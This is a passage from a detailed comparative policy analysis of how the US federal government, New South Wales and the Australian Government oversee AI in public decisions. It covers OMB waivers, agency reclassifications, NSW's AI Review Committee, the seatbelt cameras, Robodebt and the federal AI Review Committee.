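| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides, on two grounds | Same officer, same grounds |

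The 2024 and 2025 OMB memos state the grounds for a waiver in the same words, although Langevin describes the 2025 grounds as more permissive. The larger change was in who can exempt a system without a waiver. Under the 2024 memo, only the Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption that the minimum practices applied to a system, and had to report doing so to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 memo lets a lower official rebut it, and that official may well belong to the programme that wants the system.

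OMB also gave up its only power over individual systems, which was to grant or refuse extensions of the compliance deadline. Under the 2024 memo, an agency that couldn't meet the deadline for a particular use had to apply to OMB for an extension, with a justification, an account of how it was reducing the risks in the meantime, and a plan to comply. OMB could extend the deadline only once.

The opt-out would have helped some claimants but not all. It did not apply to AI that an agency used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, so the benefits department could have avoided it by treating its flags as a fraud check. The 2024 memo did more to address how officials work with the system. It required agencies to identify which decisions the AI could not make without additional human oversight, and to train operators to resist automation bias. The 2025 memo kept the general duties of oversight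 and training but dropped both details.

### The April 2026 deadline

When the deadline arrived, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. Some had complied, but others had reclassified AI uses, still had work to do or appeared to have missed the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
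|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use; had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
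| State | Retired one high-impact use; the other two met some of the practices, with no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the practices |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Had terminated nothing; its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
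| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses.

These results rely heavily on the agencies' own accounts. The NASA spokesperson's account differed from the agency's inventory, which nobody would have noticed if the inventory had been private. The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do and appears to have done it, but a completed field shows only that the department gave an answer, not that a clinician can catch the system's mistakes. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although it had known about the deadline for a year.

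An agency can reclassify an AI use without trying to evade the rules. The two uses that the Department of Energy moved out of the high-impact category were Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Such an assistant may well not be a principal basis for any decision about a person. An agency would need a much better explanation for classifying a system that screens benefit claims as not high-impact.

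### Why agencies rarely need a waiver

Agencies have hardly used the waiver. In the autumn of 2025, FedScoop found compliance plans from about 20 agencies, and none of the plans reported an approved waiver. At the April deadline, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The department had exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

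This could mean that agencies are following the practices. But classifying a system as not high-impact is easier than waiving a practice for it, because the classification exempts the system from all seven practices and doesn't have to be certified every year.

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 2,133 the year before (Smith 2026, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*). About 12% were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the two older categories for 2024 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The number of uses under the stricter rules still rose, from about 340 to about 430. Agencies determined that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses of their kind are. That is roughly one for every four uses classified as high-impact.

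The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. It was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but the Department of Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the category. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* notes that the few uses the department had placed under the stricter rules a year earlier were no longer there. One of them parsed border agency data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. The inventory doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the department misclassified anything. Still, two is surprisingly few for a health department, since OMB's definition of high-impact includes human health.

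Many agencies justified their determinations by stating that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets human resources policy for the federal government, endorsed this reasoning for hiring. OMB's list includes screening job applicants, but OPM advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM considers that an official's review justifies the decision if the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

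An official who did all of this would be meaningfully involved. But once an agency relies on the official's review to classify the system as not high-impact, the memo no longer requires the agency to train that official, monitor the results or have someone independent review the process. The same problem arises with residual risk. Under OPM's reasoning, the benefits department could cite its caseworkers' check as a reason it doesn't have to find out how well that check works.

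Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected to this part. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the final choice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to avoid, but agencies would also have to spend time testing many tools that make little difference to anyone.

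### A licence-plate tool that became a pilot

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a tool called License Plate Capture and Analysis, which became operational in September 2025. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces for law enforcement, and the department classified the tool as high-impact.

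The department's January 2026 inventory listed all of the tool's safeguards as "in-progress". This was allowed because the deadline was not until 3 April. By then, the department had to complete the safeguards, waive them or stop using the tool, unless the tool qualified as a pilot.

The department published its next inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department listed the tool as a pilot, gave no reason for the change and deleted all the safeguard fields. FedScoop mentions no waiver for the tool.

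If the tool meets the conditions for a pilot, the department can keep using it without completing the minimum practices. But it had already been running for about ten months, a long time for a pilot of limited duration, and drivers can't realistically opt out of having their number plates read. A waiver would have required the department to give OMB and the public a justification. Because the tool is classed as a pilot, its public entry doesn't show whether an officer has to check a match before acting on it, or whether a driver can contest a mistake.

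In the same inventory, Customs and Border Protection also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. But the department did explain why it had downgraded a visa database, describing it as an advanced search function, and the Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool up to high-impact.

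### Whether publication keeps the choice honest

The weak point of this design is that the same official promotes AI and decides on exemptions from the safeguards. A Chief AI Officer who has to show that the agency is adopting AI quickly has a reason to grant a waiver or accept a doubtful classification. The problem predates the current administration, since OMB's 2024 memo also told these officers to advocate for AI within their agencies and let them waive practices. Giving the job to an existing official can make the conflict worse. At Homeland Security, the Chief AI Officer is also the Chief Information Officer, whose office supplies the department's technology.

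The main argument for letting this official grant waivers is that he or she knows the agency's work. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If one safeguard were incomplete, switching the models off might do more harm than leaving them on, and someone inside the department is better placed to judge this quickly than a budget office. The official must put the reasons in writing, take personal responsibility for them and publish a summary.

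This defence works reasonably well for waivers, but agencies have mostly used other routes. A lower official can make the classification, and the department doesn't have to publish its reasons for calling a system a pilot. The July inventory shows that agencies sometimes omit their reasons even where they must publish them. Publication let outsiders compare the January and July versions and notice what was missing, but the 2025 memo doesn't explain what OMB will do if an agency leaves out a justification or gives a poor one.

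Auditors have so far mainly checked whether the inventories are complete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, previously found most agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. In February 2026 it found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information. But the entries include little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards. An inventory can contain all the required information without showing whether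 anyone checks the licence-plate matches.

Homeland Security has since given its Chief AI Officer more power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review these waivers, that neither Congress nor the public is told about them, and that they never expire.

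The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow OMB's steps before excusing a high-impact system from the minimum practices. But M-25-21 does not ban large-scale monitoring, and its reporting and publication rules cover only waivers of its own practices. If the officer waived the department's ban on such monitoring, those rules would not seem to require the department to disclose it.

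## New South Wales: compulsory referral, advice that does not bind

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) has a central committee that examines individual AI systems, a feature Canada dropped from its draft directive. An agency must refer its riskiest systems to this AI Review Committee for advice. The agency then decides whether to follow the advice and whether to use the system.

### From self-assessment to advice

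The rules come from Digital NSW, the part of the state's Department of Customer Service that leads digital policy across the government. If the benefits department were a NSW agency, its flagging system would go through these steps:

1. The department registers the system on the government's assessment platform. The state's AI Operational Policy of July 2026 requires this for every AI use, as Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reports.
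2. If registration shows that the system needs an assessment, staff answer 16 questions on matters such as its autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences. Built-in scoring turns the answers into a risk level, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, an interview with an adviser in the state's Office for AI.
3. If the result is high or critical, the department must refer the system to the committee.
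4. The committee reviews the system and advises on how to reduce the risks.
5. The department decides what to do. The advice is advisory, and agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, the committee's official page.
6. The department repeats the assessment whenever the system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes, as Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains.

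The committee therefore holds none of the five powers in binding form.

Ten of the committee's 12 listed members come from outside the state government, including specialists in human rights law, privacy, data science and cyber security. The other two are the head of Digital NSW and an assistant commissioner of the state's police. The assistant commissioner chairs his force's ethics board for AI and biometrics, so he knows the subject well, but a review of any police referral would be fully independent only if he stepped aside.

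Edward Santow, a former national Human Rights Commissioner, became the committee's chair in September 2025. He is its first independent chair, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. The government announced his appointment together with the Office for AI, a part of Digital NSW whose job includes promoting the use of AI across the public sector. An outside chair gives the committee some distance from officials who want agencies to adopt AI. Chief AI Officers in US agencies lack that distance.

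### Garnishee orders and the first framework

Revenue NSW, the agency that collects the state's fines and debts, used an automated system for garnishee orders, which take money a person owes directly from their wages or bank account. The system emptied the bank accounts of some vulnerable people because of a lack of human oversight, according to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. The case led to calls for more visibility of AI in government decisions and added to the pressure for central review.

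It also raises Miller's point that nobody can delegate a statutory function to an automated system. If a statute empowers an official to make garnishee orders, and a system issues one without that official deciding anything, it is hard to say that anyone with legal authority made the order.

Adding an officer at the end doesn't solve this if the officer approves several thousand orders with one click, because they haven't considered whether any particular debtor should lose the money. An officer who sees each debtor's circumstances and can hold an order back would come much closer to passing the legal test Sales proposes.

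The state's first assessment framework, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022), became mandatory for agencies in March 2022. The state's accompanying AI Ethics Policy committed agencies not to use AI to make "unilateral decisions" that affect citizens or their human rights. Under the framework, agencies were to rate risk partly by how much a person was involved.

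| Risk rating in 2022 | What the AI does | Official examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Analyses non-sensitive data for people to read | Report on historical data |
| Low | Alerts people, or acts without routine oversight, with minimal potential for harm | Alarm system, automated door |
| Midrange | Gives decisions or recommendations for a person to act on, with some potential for harm, or analyses sensitive data | Public chatbot, red light camera |
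| High | Acts alone to protect people's safety, or acts within a set range and passes exceptions to a person | Anti-lock brakes, loan application system |
| Very high | Acts alone in ways that can harm people's wellbeing | Autonomous reviews of benefits eligibility |

In NSW, the human's role helps determine the risk level, whereas Canada uses the risk level to decide what role a human must have. A benefits system that refused claims by itself would be "very high risk" on the NSW scale, but the same system with a caseworker acting on its flags could be midrange. This gives the department a reason to include a caseworker, but the scale doesn't distinguish a caseworker who investigates each flag from one who accepts them all.

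Other parts of the 2022 framework did address the quality of oversight. Agencies had to consider whether the system had enough experienced human oversight, and whether staff might rely on the system too much or ignore it because of frequent false alerts. The framework also divided responsibility among four officers, one each for the use of the AI's output, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and the data. One person could not hold all four roles.

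An agency that could not answer a question had to treat it as a midrange risk if the project went ahead, and midrange was also the threshold for referral. This was more cautious than Canada's rule, which gives an unknown answer the lowest score.

### How the threshold moved

Under the 2022 rules, an agency had to submit a project for review if its residual risk was midrange or higher. Projects that cost more than $5 million or received money from the state's Digital Restart Fund needed review whatever their risk rating.

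The government narrowed the risk test from October 2024, requiring external review only for systems with high residual risk, InnovationAus reported. Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*, a federal summary of the state's rules, describes this as risk that "remains high or greater" after the agency has applied all its mitigations and controls.

The change could have removed the committee from the benefits department's process. If a caseworker's check and other controls lowered the system's risk from very high to midrange, the department had to refer the system in 2022 but not in late 2024. Under the later rules, the committee would have had no opportunity to ask whether the caseworker's check worked as well as the department assumed. Large projects still received some central attention because Digital NSW built AI assurance into its wider process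 for digital projects over $5 million, according to its *What’s new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework*.

A later redesign, after the state's October 2025 guidance on AI agents, fixed much of this problem. The 16 questions measure inherent risk and are scored automatically. Daniel Ward, the adviser in the Office for AI, said the government wanted a less subjective method than asking agencies to rate themselves. Unlike Canada's process, the first stage of the new process has no deduction for mitigation, so good record-keeping alone should not take a system below the referral threshold.

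Human involvement can still affect the score because one of the topics is the system's autonomy. A department that describes its system as merely advising a caseworker might get a lower rating than one that admits the caseworker usually accepts the advice. The benefits system would probably still have to be referred. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot would rate as high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive, and the agency would have to refer it to the committee.

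| Date | Which systems an agency must refer | Risk that counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Midrange or higher, plus projects over $5 million or with Digital Restart Fund money | Residual |
| October 2024 | High or greater | Residual |
| After October 2025 | High or critical | Inherent |
| July 2026 | High or critical, with registration of every AI use | Inherent |

The redesign also made assessments faster. The old process could take more than 40 hours, and Ward says the new first stage takes 15 minutes. Higher-risk systems then go through more detailed questions and controls. The shorter first stage should encourage agencies to assess more of their systems, although its 16 questions are easier to answer carelessly than a long questionnaire that needs several specialists.

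In July 2026, the AI Operational Policy replaced the Ethics Policy and adopted Australia's national AI ethics principles. A government circular, DCS-2026-02, makes compliance mandatory. Each agency must appoint an accountable official, register its AI uses, assess those that need it and refer the riskiest. These duties concern process, and Gliddon's summary of them includes no rule on which decisions a person must make. Nothing in the summary directly replaces the old commitment against unilateral decisions by AI.

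The 2022 framework told agencies to document any decision not to follow a recommendation and the reasons for it. This resembled a "comply or explain" rule, except that the explanation went into the agency's own file, where a member of the public might obtain it through an access request. The committee's current page describes its advice as advisory and does not mention a duty to give reasons.

### Where AI agents need a person

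AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. In the benefits department, an agent might collect a claimant's payroll records, compare them with the claim, draft a refusal and send it. Asking whether a person makes "the decision" is less helpful here, because the agent makes many small choices before the refusal.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) advises agencies to name an owner for each agent. The owner should define what the agent can do alone, what needs human approval and what only a human may do, and prevent the agent from changing those limits. The benefits department might let the agent request records by itself, require approval before it contacts an employer, and reserve refusals for a caseworker.

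The guidance recommends starting pilots with minimal autonomy and a human in the loop. The agency should decide where the agent must stop for a human check, and test before launch whether staff can take over manually and reverse what the agent has done. The guidance also suggests comparing the results of people alone, AI alone and the two together. That comparison could show whether a caseworker's check improves decisions, which is an assumption behind most of the rules described so far.

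None of this is mandatory. The guidance describes approval checkpoints as optional for autonomous agents, with the owner watching for anomalies instead. However, the general framework requires agencies to assess programs that use agents and the committee to review high-risk projects, as The Lismore App reported when the government released the guidance. An agency could therefore choose supervision over case-by-case approval, and the committee could only advise it to reconsider.

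### The committee's record

Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen assessments of high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, and that all of them needed changes to pass. The projects included work in health and emergency services, and a facial matching system that Service NSW wanted for faster background checks on people who work with children.

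This is the best available evidence that the review has some effect. It also suggests that agencies were willing to revise their plans even though they weren't legally obliged to follow the advice. But the figures don't show whether the committee asked for a caseworker with more authority or a clearer privacy notice, or whether the agencies kept to the changes after launch. The sample is also only a dozen projects, which had been selected for their cost or risk.

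No comparable figure exists for later years. The committee's official page lists contact details and biographies of its members, but no advice, minutes or count of reviews. Journalists and claimants therefore can't use it to compare the committee's advice with the agency's final design. Canada at least requires a published review or summary for systems rated Level II or higher.

There is also no published measure of how often agencies accept the advice. In 2024 Daniel Roelink, then a director at Digital NSW and now head of the Office for AI, said officials were looking at how to measure compliance with the framework. The state's auditors have since checked whether agencies completed their assessments, but this does not show whether agencies followed the committee's recommendations. The Audit Office of NSW's 2026–2029 work plan includes a performance audit of agencies' use of AI.

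Agencies with large projects may have a practical reason to follow the committee's advice. These projects go through a central assurance process that Digital NSW administers for the state's Treasury. Laura Christie, the head of Digital NSW, has described this process as the gateway for investment in government technology. An agency that rejected the committee's advice might have to defend that choice when it sought funding. Agencies would face less of this pressure over a cheap system or one they already run.

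### The seatbelt cameras

The state's system for detecting seatbelt offences is the most detailed public example of a project that went through the committee. Transport for NSW introduced it in July 2024, building on the cameras and procedures it already used to catch drivers holding mobile phones. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) presents it as a case study in applying the state's AI framework.

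The system's cameras scan more than 100 million trips. A private company provides the AI, which looks for patterns in the photographs and estimates whether each one shows an offence. The system promptly and permanently deletes images that don't indicate an offence, and most images are never seen by a person.

If the AI finds a possible offence, at least three people review it before the driver receives a penalty. They see an image cropped to the parts relevant to the offence and can reject the case if they don't see the offence themselves. Trained officers at Revenue NSW make the final decision to issue a penalty. A driver can then ask Revenue NSW for a review or take the matter to court.

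The design mixes two levels of human involvement. The AI decides on its own when to take no action, but people make any decision to penalise a driver. If the AI wrongly clears a driver, the offence goes unpunished, but if it wrongly flags one, several people would also have to miss the error before the driver was penalised.

The safeguard is strong in principle, and a photograph gives the reviewers something concrete to check. But their three judgements may not be independent, because each reviewer may assume that the others will catch a mistake, and all of them know that the AI has flagged the image. The workload could also affect how carefully they check. If the AI flagged one trip in a thousand, 100 million trips would produce 100,000 cases and at least 300,000 checks. The Audit Office doesn't report how many cases the reviewers reject or how long they spend on each image, so it is hard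 to tell how much they correct the AI.

No source shows that the AI Review Committee's advice led to this safeguard. The Audit Office states that the project was among the first to go to the committee and describes the human reviewers, but doesn't report what the committee advised. The reviewers could have been part of the original plan. Transport for NSW already had procedures for phone offences, worked with its lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner on the privacy controls, and needed changes to legislation, which passed in 2023. The committee might have strengthened the human check, approved of it or said nothing about it.

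The Audit Office has good reasons to present the case as a success, but they concern the benefits of detecting offences and are not evidence about the committee. Monash University's accident research centre estimated through modelling that the program would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years, and early data suggests that more people are wearing seatbelts.

The case also shows how much the referral threshold matters. The 2022 framework gave a red light camera as an example of midrange risk, so a similar rating would have sent the seatbelt cameras to the committee at that time. Under the residual-risk test of October 2024, a midrange rating would not have been enough to require referral. The 2024 rules offered some protection, since NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) named automated decisions on issuing infringements as an example of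 potentially elevated risk. But an agency could answer that its officers, not the AI, made those decisions.

### Systems that never reach the committee

The committee can question a caseworker's role in a system only if it knows about the system. To refer one, the agency must first recognise that it is using AI, record the system, assess it accurately and send the result to the committee.

The 2026 audit found gaps early in this sequence. The auditors examined ten agencies with the highest use of AI or the most to gain from it. All ten had an AI register, but four registers listed only AI that the agency had assessed under the state framework. Those registers can't reveal systems that the agency has not assessed.

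The auditors also selected 15 projects. Agencies had applied the framework to 13 of them, and the other two were older than the framework. Agencies had not carried out a cyber risk assessment for four of the 15. The auditors chose projects that they could identify, so these results can't be read as compliance rates for all government AI. The state had almost 200 automated decision systems at the last count that InnovationAus reported, most of them developed without a specific regulatory framework.

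Old systems are a particular problem because the rules on them have been unclear. The Audit Office found that Revenue NSW had not revisited its risk assessment for the garnishee system since 2023, according to Cyber Daily's October 2025 report, *Audit on Revenue NSW found gaps in agency’s AI risk mitigation*. Revenue NSW had also not reassessed its tools against the state's framework, though the auditors accepted that it was not required to.

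One of those tools estimates whether a person is vulnerable. Revenue NSW can use the result to take them out of the garnishee process, which helps protect them from the harm that first drew attention to the system. The tool's overall accuracy was 83% in April 2025, down from a reported 97% in July 2021. These figures don't show how many vulnerable people the tool missed, and anyone it missed could still be subject to a garnishee order. Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so the auditors could not tell whether the lower figure met the agency's expectations. They told the agency to keep a current risk assessment for every automation and AI tool, as iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported.

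The 2026 audit was firmer. It accepted that agencies did not have to apply the framework retrospectively, but noted that current guidance covers a system's whole life, so agencies need to assess the AI they already run. It recommended that by 30 June 2027 they assess all AI systems that require it. A reassessment could send an old system to the committee for the first time, though by then staff and claimants may have depended on it for years.

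Agencies may also judge their own systems too favourably. In 2024 Abigail Boyd, a member of the state parliament, asked about police use of facial recognition technology that had shown racial bias in American examples. The police had told her that they had not tested it for bias, and she asked whether they had simply assessed it themselves and "ticked it off" as not risky. In written answers published by NSW Parliament, the Department of Customer Service, which is responsible for the framework, suggested that she ask the police. It did not say whether the police had assessed the system or what rating they had given it.

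Some staff may not know that the rules apply to them. Jessica Ho, who directed technology assurance at Digital NSW, said in 2024 that many people were using AI without realising it. The 2026 audit also warned about suppliers using AI on an agency's behalf and staff using tools the agency hasn't approved.

The registration rule of July 2026 should help with several of these problems. Agencies previously completed the redesigned assessment in a spreadsheet and kept it in their own records, so central officials could not easily notice a missing one. With every use registered on a shared platform, the Office for AI could look for high-risk systems that have no referral, or ask why two similar systems have different ratings. It could check only the systems that agencies register, and it would need staff to do so.

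The policy also excludes standard automation that follows predefined logic and generates no predictions or recommendations for use in decisions. This keeps simple scripts and spreadsheets away from the committee, which could not review them all. But a fixed rule can do serious damage without any AI, as the federal Robodebt scheme did. An agency might conclude that the policy didn't cover a debt system that applied a simple rule to everyone with an unpaid fine, even if the system could empty a person's bank account.

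## The Australian Government: an advisory committee after Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian Government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. A royal commission later examined how the scheme had caused harm, and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government has since set up a committee to advise agencies on AI, but has not yet legislated the framework.

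### How Robodebt worked

The scheme compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which an annual figure can't show. If the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

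Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging spread the $26,000 across the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student therefore appeared to have hidden $13,000 and to owe back some of the benefits.

Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips before calculating a debt. The online version of the scheme, introduced in 2016, removed most of this work. Recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier, and the scheme could raise a debt without an officer looking at the case.

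In 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out this warning. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. The government did not concede in court that the method was unlawful until November 2019.

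When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that debt. A caseworker who compared the student's payslips with the claim could have caught the error in that case, but only someone with authority over the whole scheme could have stopped the averaging.

The royal commission reported in July 2023. Its recommendation on a legal framework called for a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. The monitoring body would examine the technical side of automated systems and whether they treated people fairly.

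### The unfinished legal framework

Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making. It also accepted that any framework had to make automation much more transparent and give people clear routes to review. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and asked the Attorney-General to lead its development.

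Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. She points out in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the framework the commission recommended still doesn't exist. Her bill would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and guarantee a right to review. It was still before the lower house in November, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on Australia's reforms. The Attorney-General's Department had not given a date for its own draft. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned that month that the government risked repeating Robodebt, and called for an independent body with power to inspect and investigate automated systems.

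Meanwhile, Parliament still considers automation one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials who commission legislation that Senate committees will look for provisions that let a system make discretionary decisions or apply criteria too rigidly. The committees will also ask whether anyone consulted the Attorney-General's Department. In this form of central review, the committees examine the power to automate but not the system that an agency later builds.

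A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Santow, who chairs the NSW committee, objected that people would find it harder to have an automated decision reviewed.

The aged care system already shows how a person can take part in a decision without any power over it. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about older people's needs, and the government's Integrated Assessment Tool has used it to classify how much support they receive. The assessors could not override the result, even if they knew it was wrong. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were classified for less support. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review and a Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation of complaints.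 It also reports that a bill to let assessors override the tool had passed only the Senate.

People may also not know that a computer made the decision. In research published in January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published its policy on doing so. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details of automated decision-making, according to *Automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This should improve disclosure, but claimants won't be able to learn from a privacy policy whether anyone checked their case.

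### What agencies must do

For AI, the government has relied on policy instead of legislation. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, wrote a policy that took effect in September 2024 and replaced it with a stronger version on 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). According to *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026), 56 government entities reported using AI in 2023–24, up from 36 the year before.

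The policy covers AI that could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influence administrative decisions or affect the public without human review, among other uses. The benefits department's flagging system would clearly qualify. Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* and Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* set out what the department would have to do:

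1. Name an accountable owner for the system, who answers for its assessment and monitoring. A separate accountable official answers for the policy across the whole department.
2. Put the system on an internal register, with its owner and its risk ratings before and after safeguards. The department sends the register to the DTA every six months.
3. Start an impact assessment at the design stage, and finish it and apply the agreed safeguards before launch.
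4. If the inherent risk is high, put the system under a designated board or senior executive, notify the DTA of the decision to deploy it, and review it at least once a year.
5. Monitor the system after launch and update the assessment when its scope or operation changes materially.

Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to bring existing uses under the policy. The DTA's notification requirement helps it keep track of high-risk uses across government and isn't meant to stop an agency from deploying a system.

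These rules don't set a default level of human involvement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) suggests ways to make officials think about an output before they accept it. For example, a system could offer several options instead of one answer, or alert an official who has accepted a risky decision. The guidance also recommends studying how officials use the system to see whether these measures work. The benefits department should consider this guidance, but it can still let the system refuse claims automatically if the law permits.

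In a January 2026 statement, the Department of Social Services, whose lawyers had warned about Robodebt, promised that a human would check every AI output before anyone acted on it, and ruled out using AI in activities that significantly affect individuals. Most of the policy's requirements were still "in development", according to the machine-written notes in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. This wasn't a breach, because the deadlines had not yet passed. But outsiders can't tell from the promise how much time the checker has, or how often they change anything.

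### What goes to the committee

On 22 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the AI Review Committee. Before deployment, the committee gives agencies non-binding advice on new AI uses that have high residual risk or that the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It also advises on serious AI incidents after the agency has finished its own response.

The first of these grounds depends on the agency's opinion of its own safeguards. Suppose the benefits department assesses its flagging system as follows:

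- Before new safeguards, the department rates the risk as high.
- The department then plans for a caseworker to read every flagged claim before refusing it. It decides that caseworkers will catch most errors and rates the residual risk as medium.
- A medium residual rating does not meet the committee's high-risk test. Unless the department also considers the system especially sensitive, complex or novel, it has no ground for referral.

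As under the NSW rules of October 2024, the caseworker's check means that the system does not go to the committee, which might have questioned it. In the earlier example, that check cut wrongful refusals from 500 to 200. If caseworkers rush and catch only one error in ten, 450 remain. The department could write "medium" on the form in either case, and the committee would have no occasion to ask for the figures.

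The DTA advises agencies to choose the higher inherent rating when they are uncertain, which is more cautious than Canada's rule. But its guidance has no similar advice for the residual rating, which the agency chooses after explaining how its safeguards affected the risk. Even the inherent rating assumes that existing standard controls are in place. If caseworkers already read every claim, the department might count their check in the inherent rating, before it considers new safeguards.

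There is a reasonable case for using residual risk, because a committee of six can't examine every government system, and agencies probably most need help where safeguards still leave a high risk. But the threshold depends on a system's owners recognising that the risk is still high, so it misses systems whose owners are wrongly confident. Western Australia sets a lower threshold. According to the WA Government's *AI Advisory Board* (2025), the state's board considers projects with a mid-range residual risk, as well as those that cost more than $5 million or have money from a state digital fund. The benefits system would meet that test, and probably the current NSW test too.

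The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) could catch some of what the federal committee misses. It receives both ratings in each agency's register, so it could look for systems that drop from high to medium and ask what evidence supports the change. The DTA's *Trust*, part of the government's November 2025 plan for AI in the public service, proposed that the committee study whole areas of use, such as predictive analytics in compliance work. The committee could then examine caseworkers' checks in several agencies without waiting for a referral. The June announcement does not include such studies among the committee's three kinds of advice.

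It is also unclear whether referral is mandatory. The plan was to amend the policy and the assessment tool to add a step for high-risk uses, but the June announcement describes only what the committee advises on, not whether agencies must refer anything to it.

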